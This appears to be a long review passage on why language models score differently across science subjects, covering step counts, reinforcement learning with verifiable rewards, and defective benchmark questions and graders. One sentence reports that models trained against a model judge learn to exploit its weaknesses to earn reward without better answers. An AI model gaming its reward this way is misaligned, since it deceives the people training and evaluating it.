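When models score differently in biology and physics, the cause could be the subject or the kind of thinking the questions require. *UGPhysics* (2025) allows a comparison of recall and derivation within one subject. It contains 5,520 problems from undergraduate exercise books, in Chinese and English, and reports results for 31 models. GPT-4o sorted the problems by the main skill each one requires, based on the question and its official solution.

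The table shows the percentage of English-language problems that four of the models solved. The last two are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model.

| Model | Knowledge recall | Applying laws | Practical application | Mathematical derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.8 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 20.7 |
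| GPT-4o | 63.4 | 42.5 | 34.5 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 64.4 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 38.6 |
| o1-mini | 69.2 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 42.2 |

All 31 models did better on recall than on derivation, in both languages. This is the strongest support for the view among these studies, because a general weakness in physics can't explain the gap. The gap narrowed but persisted in the better models, from 33 points for GPT-4o-mini to 32 for GPT-4o and 27 for o1-mini.

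The comparison has weaknesses besides the flaws in some of the problems. More than a third of the recall problems are in atomic physics, while about 40% of the derivations are in quantum or classical mechanics, so the two sets differ in topic as well as skill. The researchers also capped responses at 4,096 tokens for standard models and 8,192 for reasoning models, and a response that reaches the cap may contain no final answer. This makes long derivations look harder than they are, especially for reasoning models, which write the most.

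Human annotators also examined 100 of o1-mini's wrong answers. The most common causes were flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and misapplied laws, rather than slips in calculation. In one case, the model had to find the current in a metal disc spinning through a magnetic field. It added up the current over the wrong area, then replaced its result with a different formula that it called standard. The model chose the wrong method from the start, so this answer doesn't fit well with the error argument, which assumes that a model knows how to do each step of a derivation but sometimes gets one wrong.

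### The same problems with new numbers

A model may also get a calculation right because it has seen the answer before. *SciDA* (2025), a test from ByteDance and Peking University, checks for this by changing the numbers in about 1,000 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, taken mostly from olympiads and university textbooks. Each problem has a program that calculates the right answer for any permitted values. The researchers tested models on every problem with its original numbers and with five random sets of new ones.

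Scores fell for every model. The paper reports that they fell most in mathematics, then physics, and less in chemistry and biology. It suggests that mathematics and physics problems need longer chains of thought, and that they often use familiar numbers that models can memorise. But this pattern is less clear in the paper's own results. This table shows the scores of GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and the reasoning model o3, with the fall as a share of the original score.

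| Subject | GPT-4o, original numbers | GPT-4o, new numbers | Relative fall | o3, original numbers | o3, new numbers | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61.9% | 31.0% | 50% | 82.3% | 49.7% | 40% |
| Chemistry | 23.8% | 12.7% | 47% | 49.0% | 32.7% | 33% |
| Physics | 19.8% | 8.8% | 55% | 37.4% | 28.3% | 24% |
| Mathematics | 24.8% | 6.8% | 72% | 55.2% | 41.7% | 24% |

Biology scores fell the most in percentage points for all 13 models with separate subject scores. In relative terms, mathematics scores fell the most for seven of these models, including all three versions of GPT-4o, and biology scores fell the most for five, all reasoning models. The paper's claim therefore fits GPT-4o well, but the opposite is true for o3.

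The size of the fall is also hard to interpret, because changing the numbers in a problem does not add steps. It can remove the benefit of a memorised answer, but it can also replace convenient values with awkward ones. An experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that awkward arithmetic was part of the cause. When the numbers changed, the model's overall score fell by 19 points without a tool for running code and by 12 points with one.

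Biology stayed ahead of the other subjects even though every problem required a numerical answer, so its lead can't come only from questions answered by recalling a fact. The biology calculations may have been easier. Among medium-difficulty problems with new numbers, o3 scored 42% in biology, 38% in mathematics, 36% in chemistry and 25% in physics. Biology's lead over mathematics and chemistry is much smaller in this comparison, but its lead over physics remains large.

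*SciDA* also examines samples of wrong answers from o3 and GPT-4o. In mathematics, physics and chemistry, at least two-thirds of the errors were in calculation, including mistakes with units and precision. In biology, logical errors were almost as common as calculation errors. This seems to conflict with the o1-mini errors in *UGPhysics*, where calculation was a minor cause. The difference may come from the problems, since *SciDA* accepts only numbers as answers while *UGPhysics* includes many formulas. A model can therefore fail at multi-step reasoning in at least two ways, by choosing the wrong method or by making mistakes while carrying out the right one.

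### What the view predicts

If the number of steps causes the gap between subjects, the gap should grow as physics and mathematics problems get longer. It should disappear when problems have the same number of equally difficult steps, so a ten-step genetics problem should be about as hard for a model as a ten-step mechanics problem. None of these studies tested this directly by counting the steps in its problems and comparing subjects on that basis.

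If the view is right, the gap should also persist in stronger models, although the formula implies that it will shrink on a fixed test. A model with a success rate of 0.98 per step solves 55% of thirty-step problems, while a model with a rate of 0.999 would score that low on problems of about 600 steps. If stronger models do almost equally well in biology and physics on a school exam, supporters can reasonably answer that the exam's problems are now too short to reveal the difference, but they would then have to show that the gap returns on longer ones.

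If a model scores higher in mathematics than in biology on questions of comparable level, and the mathematics questions have more steps, something other than the number of steps must explain the higher score. A model that gets each of *n* steps right independently with probability *p* gets them all right with probability *pⁿ*, which is never greater than *p*. A derivation therefore can't be more reliable than one of its own steps unless the model corrects its mistakes, and even with correction, more steps don't make a problem easier.

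## The view that training decides which subjects a model is good at

A model's score on long problems depends on how often it makes mistakes and how often it catches them, and training can change both. On this view, early models did badly in physics and mathematics because of what developers had trained them on and how little they could write before answering, both of which developers can change.

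The best argument for this view is that reasoning models do much better than earlier models in physics and mathematics, although both kinds produce one token at a time. Developers changed the training and let models write for longer, which removed much of what had held the earlier models back.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The main change was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model tries problems and earns a reward whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced its reasoning model of that name. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by repeating four steps:

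1. The model writes 16 separate solutions to a problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer in a marked place.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one. If the problem asks for computer code, the program runs the code on test cases.
3. Each correct solution earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. Solutions also earn a reward for following the required layout.
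4. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on how a solution compares with the other 15. If solution *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose the model gets the skier problem right in 4 of 16 attempts, all in the required layout. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes but not always.

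The program checks only the final answer and the layout, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. Over millions of attempts, though, training reinforces habits that tend to produce right answers. R1-Zero's solutions grew much longer during training, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of this. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

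### Which answers a program can check

Mathematics suits this method very well. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that mathematical problems are well defined and that the answer is often a single number or expression. Much of physics is similar, although the program also has to handle units and rounding.

Biology answers are harder to check automatically. A good answer may explain a mechanism or propose an experiment, and two correct answers may have few words in common. In organic synthesis, which means making a given molecule from simpler ones, several routes may work, and a checker has to judge whether each reaction would happen. Developers can turn such questions into multiple-choice ones, but then the model is also rewarded for lucky guesses.

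A second language model could judge the open-ended answers. DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning problems because, in long training runs, models learn to earn rewards by exploiting the judge's weaknesses without giving better answers. It used model judges for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, met the same difficulty when they collected training problems in six areas. They could check mathematics answers with a fixed rule, but they needed a small language model to check science answers. They started with about 162,000 mathematics problems and 232,000 science problems. After they removed duplicates and problems that were unsuitable, too easy or unreliable, 54,400 mathematics problems and 3,600 science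 problems remained. Part of the difference arose because they filtered science more strictly, as its problems and its checker were less reliable.

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) provides some evidence on individual fields. Theoria is a system for checking answers, not for training models. It rewrites a solution as small steps, each of which must rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem, and language models then check every step. Saldivar and Slivinski tried it on 65 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

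Theoria approved 34 answers, 33 of them correct. It turned down 26 other correct answers because it could not put their reasoning into checkable steps. It approved all 7 answers in general physics and 5 of 7 in high-energy particle physics, but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski give no figure for biology.

These numbers are small, and Theoria requires more than reinforcement learning does. A program can check the final answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question by comparing letters. The results suggest that good reasoning is harder to tell from a lucky answer in organic chemistry, which would make each reward less informative.

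### OpenAI's o1 on graduate-level science

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, a standard model, and o1-preview, an early version of o1. The table gives the GPQA Diamond scores in percent. "Vote" means the model answered each question 64 times and OpenAI scored its most common answer.

| Subject | GPT-4o, pass@1 | o1-preview, pass@1 | o1, pass@1 | GPT-4o, vote | o1-preview, vote | o1, vote |
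|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 | 68.6 | 89.5 | 94.2 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 43.0 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| Biology | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| All questions | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

On single attempts, GPT-4o scored slightly higher in biology than in physics, but o1 scored almost 24 points higher in physics. From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. Biology had about as much room to improve as physics, but o1 eliminated 82% of GPT-4o's errors in physics, 41% in chemistry and 20% in biology. The biology scores come from very few questions, so their exact values are unreliable, but the gain in physics is too large to dismiss.

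Voting across repeated attempts raised GPT-4o's physics score by 9 points and its biology score by less than 2. This suggests that many of its physics mistakes were slips that varied between attempts, while its biology mistakes were more consistent. Training can correct such slips without teaching the model new physics.

Supporters of the step-based view can accept most of this, since a lower error rate per step helps most with long solutions. They can't easily explain why o1 scored so much higher in physics than in biology, unless the physics questions were easier or the biology answers depended on facts that o1 lacked.

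The results also don't show how much of the change came from training and how much from thinking time. OpenAI reports that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, and it gave o1 the maximum thinking time in these tests. The company did not say how much of the training was in each subject.

### Brazilian entrance exams

University entrance exams show a similar change. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian exams. The models averaged 93.9% in the human sciences, such as history and geography, but 62.7% in mathematics. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner, scored 93.8% and 93.7% in mathematics. o3 scored 94.5% in the natural sciences, less than one point above its mathematics score. The natural sciences score combines biology, chemistry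 and physics, so we can't use it to compare o3's performance across those three subjects.

The models also labelled each question by the kind of thinking it required. On average, they answered 92.4% of the "remember" questions correctly and 69.7% of the "apply" questions, but o3, o1 and DeepSeek Reasoner scored above 90% on every kind. On the undergraduate problems in *UGPhysics*, o1-mini still did much better at recall than at derivation, so the gap may close first on easier exams.

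Godoy found that asking for a chain of thought changed most models' scores by less than one point. But every prompt asked for a fixed set of four fields (the answer, a confidence score, a difficulty rating and the label), which may have left standard models nowhere to write their working. Reasoning models do their thinking before they fill in the fields, so comparing them with standard models does not separate the effect of training from the effect of having room to think.

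The exams are also public, so the models may have seen some of the questions and answers during training. The two engineering exams remained the hardest. All 20 models together averaged 68.1% and 61.4% on them, compared with 86.2% on the national school exam.

### Mathematics ahead of physics

If training decides the order of subjects, mathematics should be ahead of physics, because mathematics has more training problems and its answers are easier to check. The Russian problems in *DOoM* allow a comparison between older and newer models. These are some of the scores, in percent:

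| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.2 | 24.5 | 18.7 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 46.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5 | 91.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.8 | 46.9 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.4 | 58.2 | 29.2 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the mathematics score rose by 44 points and the physics score by 22. The gap between the two subjects widened with reasoning models, as the training view predicts. The physics problems don't seem to come from harder sources, since 88% of them came from school-level material, compared with 48% of the mathematics problems.

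The size of the gap is less certain. The marking program compared answers as fractions, whole numbers or expressions, so it may have rejected correct physics answers with different units or rounding. Qwen2.5 72B scored 38% in mathematics but zero in physics, where a much smaller model scored 10%. This zero looks more like a problem with the answer format than with the model's physics.

Models that wrote more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.79 in mathematics and 0.60 in physics. Writing out more reasoning may improve scores, but stronger models may also tend to write more.

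*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examines what reinforcement learning changes by comparing 20 openly released models with the reasoning models they started from. All 20 had further reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Among the models whose developers published the mix of data used in this training, physics made up at most about 1%, except in one model whose data included other science subjects.

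The starting models were already much better at mathematics than at physics. When the five main models finished a solution within about 16,000 tokens, they were right 85–91% of the time on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems and 21–56% of the time on physics problems. The extra mathematics training can't have caused this gap, because it came later.

Earlier training may have been just as uneven. Two of the five models had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and one stage of R1's training used 395,285 examples in mathematics, 211,129 in programming and only 10,124 in the other sciences and engineering. But Yang did not match the two sets of problems for difficulty, so a difference in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

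Physics might be harder even with equal training, because the solver has to choose the right laws before doing any algebra. Yang and the *DOoM* paper both suggest this, but neither separates this effect from that of the amount of training.

Yang then split each change in score into three parts: finishing more answers within the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model always got wrong. With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models finished 56–90% of their mathematics solutions within these limits, but only 12–65% of their physics solutions. A tight limit can therefore lower physics scores much more than mathematics scores, even if the model could solve the problems with more tokens.

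When the starting models had enough room to finish their answers, further training mostly made them more consistent. Among the 16 models whose starting versions nearly always finished, more correct answers added about 3 percentage points to the physics score. The figure for competition mathematics was about 8 points, although Yang calculated it slightly differently. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the further-trained models seemed able to solve, just 5 held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

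These findings narrow the claim that training decides which subjects a model is good at. Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to help a model use the physics it already knows more reliably but teach it little new physics. The model has to learn which law applies, and most of how to use that law, in earlier training.

### The supply of biology problems

Biology has plenty of text but fewer training problems with checkable answers. Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *BioAlchemy*, found between 29,000 and 53,000 biology problems in each of three large collections of science questions for training. They could not easily convert the problems in two of the collections into a form a program could check.

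The topics also differed from those of current research. Computational biology accounted for 45% of the recent research articles sampled from PubMed, a large index of biomedical literature, but for 0.6%, 7% and 12% of the problems in the three collections. Botany accounted for 16% of the problems in the collection drawn from textbooks, compared with 0.6% of the articles.

Hsu and colleagues used language models to write 345,000 problems based on 77,700 research papers. Almost all the problems have answers that a program can check exactly, and most are multiple-choice. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 150,000 of these problems using reinforcement learning. Its average score on five biology tests rose from 33.7% to 42.8%, and its score on the GPQA Diamond biology questions rose from 42.6% to 62.1%. It did not improve on PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of medical papers.

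This is good evidence that a low biology score can result from training, but much weaker evidence that the skew in topics matters. When Hsu and colleagues trained the same model on biology problems from one of the older collections, it averaged 39.2%, compared with 40.4% when they used 50,000 of their own problems. Most of the gain came from having checkable biology problems at all. School and first-year exams also differ from current research, so a collection with more botany may be better preparation for those exams.

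Some of the gain may be unrelated to biology. Hsu and colleagues had no comparison model trained on the same amount of mathematics, and the training also rewarded correct formatting. Another reasoning model in their tests scored only 5% on the GPQA biology questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They suggest that it needed more space for its reasoning than the tests allowed. If so, the trained model could have improved partly by finishing its answers within the limit.

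### Whether training in one subject improves another

If training a model in mathematics also improves its science scores, the number of training problems in each subject can't fully determine the order of its scores. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested for this effect by training a model in one area and measuring its performance in others.

Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems alone. With reinforcement learning, its GPQA Diamond score rose from 42.6% to 57.7%. They also tried *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, here written by a larger model. This raised the GPQA score almost as much, to 55.9%, but lowered the score on a test of following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%. Reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged.

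Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 existing models. In most, gains in mathematics did not carry over to other areas, but they carried over more often in models trained with reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar difference on school science and health questions after training on identical data. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds less damage from reinforcement learning, but only limited gains outside mathematics.

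In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 problems from one area at a time. The table shows its accuracy in percent at the start and end of training.

| Training problems | Mathematics, start | Mathematics, end | GPQA, start | GPQA, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 | 66.3 | 10.7 | 19.6 |
| Science | 41.8 | 62.6 | 9.6 | 36.9 |
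| Logic | 36.4 | 60.6 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 | 58.4 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

Mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points whatever the model trained on, while GPQA scores depended much more on the choice of training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text contained a lot of mathematics and less science, so almost any practice in reasoning helped the model use the mathematics it had already learned.

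The GPQA figures are hard to interpret because the model started at about 10%, well below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics raised its score by 9 points, but the score was still below chance, so the gain may come more from learning the answer format than from learning science. Training on science had an extra advantage because those problems were multiple-choice, like GPQA.

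The order of training mattered too. A model trained on science alone reached 38.3% on GPQA. Its score fell to 25.4% after further training on mathematics, but a model trained on mathematics first and then science reached 40.8%. Two models trained on the same problems can therefore differ in which subjects they are good at.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other areas, but improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do only after training on the same kind of task. They give a similar explanation to Yang and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can easily draw out skills that appeared often in a model's original training text.

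An even stronger example comes from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and no mathematics problems. The share of very hard mathematics problems it could solve, given many attempts, rose from 16% to 36%.

But training in one subject doesn't always help in another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same 48,000 mathematics problems to train a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 with reinforcement learning. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Their explanation is that training makes a model favour certain methods. On the questions they examined, the Qwen model used 2.7 different methods per question after training, down from 3.2. This helps in another subject if the favoured methods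 work there, and hurts if that subject needs a method the model now rarely uses.

This could explain why o1 gained so much more in physics than in biology. Algebra, checking units and breaking a problem into parts are useful in both mathematics and physics, but they help little with a question about an unfamiliar protein. The idea remains a guess for o1, because OpenAI has not published its training data. The idea also means that a subject's score does not depend only on the number of training problems in that subject, as a strict version of the training view holds.

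### The order of subjects that training should produce

A more careful version of the view still predicts that a model's ranking of subjects will depend on how much useful training it had for each one, including training in related subjects, and how easily answers in that subject can be checked. A model trained mainly on mathematics and programming should do best in mathematics, then physics, and less well in biology and organic synthesis. Scores should improve on chemistry calculations before synthesis, and on genetics problems with numerical answers before questions about experimental design.

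The order of the subject scores should also change with the training. If a developer adds many checkable biology problems, biology scores should catch up with physics scores, even if physics problems still have more steps. Hsu and colleagues showed that biology scores can rise in this way, but they didn't measure physics or mathematics. None of these experiments was a proper test, which would train copies of one model on the same total number of biology and physics problems, in different proportions, and compare all the subject scores afterwards.

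The view is hard to test on the leading models because their developers seldom publish how much training each subject received. Without those figures, supporters of the view can explain any result by assuming that the subject with the highest score had the most training. The prediction about checking is less open to this objection because a researcher can decide, before seeing any scores, which answers a program could check.

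Long derivations with easily checked answers would test this view against the step-based one. If training matters most, models with enough training on such derivations and enough room to work through them should do better on them than on short biology questions with open-ended answers.

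## The view that the gaps come from the tests

A model's score in a subject depends on how good the model is at the subject, but also on the people who chose the questions, wrote the reference answers and built the marking program. If they made more mistakes in physics than in biology, models will look worse at physics even if they are equally good at both. Explanations based on reasoning steps or on training assume that the score measures how good a model is at the subject.

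To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the sound questions in a subject. A share *d* of all the questions are defective, so that a good answer to them earns nothing, and the marking program rejects a share *g* of the correct answers to the rest. The model's score is then

score = a(1 − d)(1 − g)

A model that can solve 90% of sound questions in both biology and physics would score 86% on a biology test with 5% defective questions and perfect marking. It would score 57% on a physics test with 30% defective questions and a marking program that rejects one correct answer in ten. The 29-point gap would come entirely from the tests.

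### An audit of six physics tests

The best evidence for this view is *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), an audit led by Yale University. Physicists who use leading models rate them more highly than the published scores suggest, so the team took text-only questions with a definite final answer from six physics tests and had physicists find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol lost marks.

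Three of the tests, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, consist mainly of exercise and exam problems or others of similar difficulty. The other three contain original questions by experts. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, and CritPt has research-level problems from most areas of physics. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects.

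In CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the auditors checked every question they had the expertise to review. In the other four tests, they checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, with between one and five attempts depending on the test. They sorted the cases into three categories:

- A *benchmark error* is a defective question or reference answer. The question may lack a necessary assumption, for example, or the reference answer may be wrong.
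- A *grader error* is a correct response to a sound question that the scoring procedure marks wrong.
- A *model error* is a wrong response to a sound question with a correct reference answer.

The auditors classed 194 of the 308 cases (63%) as benchmark errors, 95 (31%) as grader errors and 19 (6%) as model errors. They then removed or repaired the defective questions and tested the model again, using a language model to grade the answers. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy before and after.

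| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| *UGPhysics* | 100 | 82 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 21 | – | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
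| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 30 | – | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

The dashes mark tests for which the auditors had no original marks for individual questions, so they could not count grader errors.

A PHYBench problem shows how a grader error happens. Three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball of the same weight *P* rests on top. The problem is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was (√6/18)P. Both equal about 0.136P, and multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer. The marking program gave the model zero because it compares the form of the two expressions.

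The benchmark errors include a PRISM-Physics question that asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives neither a distance nor a speed. The model replied that the time couldn't be determined, and was marked wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds. An HLE question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The ratio can't be negative, but the reference answer was −√2 because of an arithmetic mistake in its last line. The model gave the correct value, 2 − √2.

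### How far the audit can be trusted

The total of 308 mixes two kinds of case. In CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the auditors counted every defective question, including any where the model's answer had been marked correct. The other four tests give a clearer figure because all 250 of their cases were answers marked wrong. Of these, 143 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and 12 were model errors.

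The rise on HLE-Physics, from 47.3% to 78.7%, needs more caution. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run. If the model's original number of correct answers stayed the same, removing those questions would by itself raise its score to 82% on the remaining 116. The rise is therefore only as reliable as the auditors' judgement that the 86 questions were defective. The auditors also did not look for defects in the questions that the model had answered correctly.

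The auditors were fairly consistent on the most important question, whether the model was at fault. Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 cases and chose the same category for 140 (71%), and a third reviewer settled the rest. Most disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the marking, and only 22 were about whether to blame the model. If the model was at fault in all 22, model errors would still make up at most 34 of the 250 cases. However, the reviewers could see an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made them agree more often.

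The result for CMT-Benchmark is more convincing because the auditors repaired 29 of its 30 defective questions, removed only one, and used the same marking procedure before and after. The repairs added missing assumptions or corrected reference answers, and the model's score rose by 26 points.

CritPt's official answers are secret, so the auditors worked out their own. With the original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they reviewed, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from differences in marking. That is plausible, but nobody outside the CritPt team can compare the two sets of answers.

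### Errors in the biology and chemistry questions

Errors in physics tests can create a gap between subjects only if tests in other subjects have fewer errors. The audit did not cover biology, chemistry or mathematics, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports many errors in the same exam's biology and chemistry answers. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for science, used human reviewers and AI tools to compare those answers with published research, and estimated that about 29% were wrong or misleading.

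The exam's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, give lower figures in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They estimate that experts disagree with the reference answer on 15.4% of all public questions, and on about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. Both that method and its result are close to FutureHouse's. The organisers add that some answers are based on the contributors' own laboratory experience, so a literature search can't confirm them. That may well be true, but if the literature gives a different answer, a model that follows it will still be marked wrong.

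The organisers also explain that errors got through because they expected reviewers only to judge whether each question met the guidelines, not to check its solution in full. After the release, they offered rewards to people who reported errors.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times to reveal suspicious cases, and a team at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decision. The team approved 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts then separately proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

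Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. Where the revisions changed the question or the answer, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14% to 52% on these questions and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only set. These two gains imply that about a quarter of the questions had a fault that could affect the score.

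One biology question with a faulty reference answer concerned a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The reference answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The correct answer was the midbrain, where the nerve begins.

If the separate estimates are right, defective questions would lower a model's score more in physics than in biology or chemistry. The Yale-led audit found 43% of the HLE-Physics questions defective, so a perfect model would score about 57%. In biology and chemistry, with 18% to 29% defective, it would score between 71% and 82%. But the three groups of reviewers used different standards, so some of this difference may come from how strict the reviewers were.

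Zhai and colleagues applied the same procedure to every subject and found the largest gains on revised questions in physics and in biology and medicine, with smaller gains in chemistry. This suggests that correcting the exam would not simply move physics up past biology. The comparison is incomplete, though, because about two-thirds or more of the answers to physics questions that failed the first check remained uncertain. In biology and medicine, they could decide on nearly all the answers to such questions, and 38% were wrong.

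### Questions that earlier models failed

Even if it had no errors, Humanity's Last Exam would be a poor guide to which subject is hardest for models, because of how its organisers chose the questions. Contributors tried each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts.

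An invented example shows how this affects subject scores. Contributors submit 1,000 questions each in biology and physics. The old models solve 80% of the biology questions and 50% of the physics questions, and the organisers keep only the questions those models failed. They then test a newer model that can solve everything the old models could, plus some of the questions they failed.

| | Biology | Physics |
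|---|---|---|
| Questions submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Questions that the old models failed | 200 | 500 |
| Of these, questions that the new model solves | 40 | 200 |
| New model's score on the published test | 20% | 40% |
| New model's score on all submitted questions | 84% | 70% |

The new model is better at biology than at physics, but it scores much higher in physics on the published test. The test measures models' progress on questions that earlier models got wrong, so the scores don't necessarily reflect how difficult each subject is as a whole.

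This way of choosing questions also favors those with wrong reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the check. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of them passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 that went forward, before human reviewers removed any.

The effect is stronger in subjects where models do well, so those subjects can end up with less reliable tests. In the invented example, if 3% of the submitted questions in each subject had wrong answers and the old models solved 80% of the sound questions in biology and 50% in physics, questions with wrong answers would make up 13% of the published biology test and 6% of the physics test.

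### Nineteen biology questions

GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level test on which o1 scored much higher in physics than in biology, avoids this problem because its questions were selected by testing people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the test kept 198 of 448 questions, those that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The non-experts were skilled people who could search the web for as long as they liked. This selection may still have affected the order of subjects, because it removed questions whose answers were easy to look up. The remaining biology questions probably contain fewer well-known facts than an ordinary biology exam.

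The larger problem is how few questions there are. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 86 in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology. OpenAI's published scores are consistent with these counts, since weighting o1's three subject scores by them gives its overall score of 77.3%. In OpenAI's voting results for biology, o1 scored 68.4% (13 out of 19) and o1-preview scored 73.7% (14 out of 19), so the apparent 5-point drop from o1-preview to o1 is a difference of one question.

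The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary if the testers had drawn a different set of similar questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.69 × 0.31/19) ≈ 0.11

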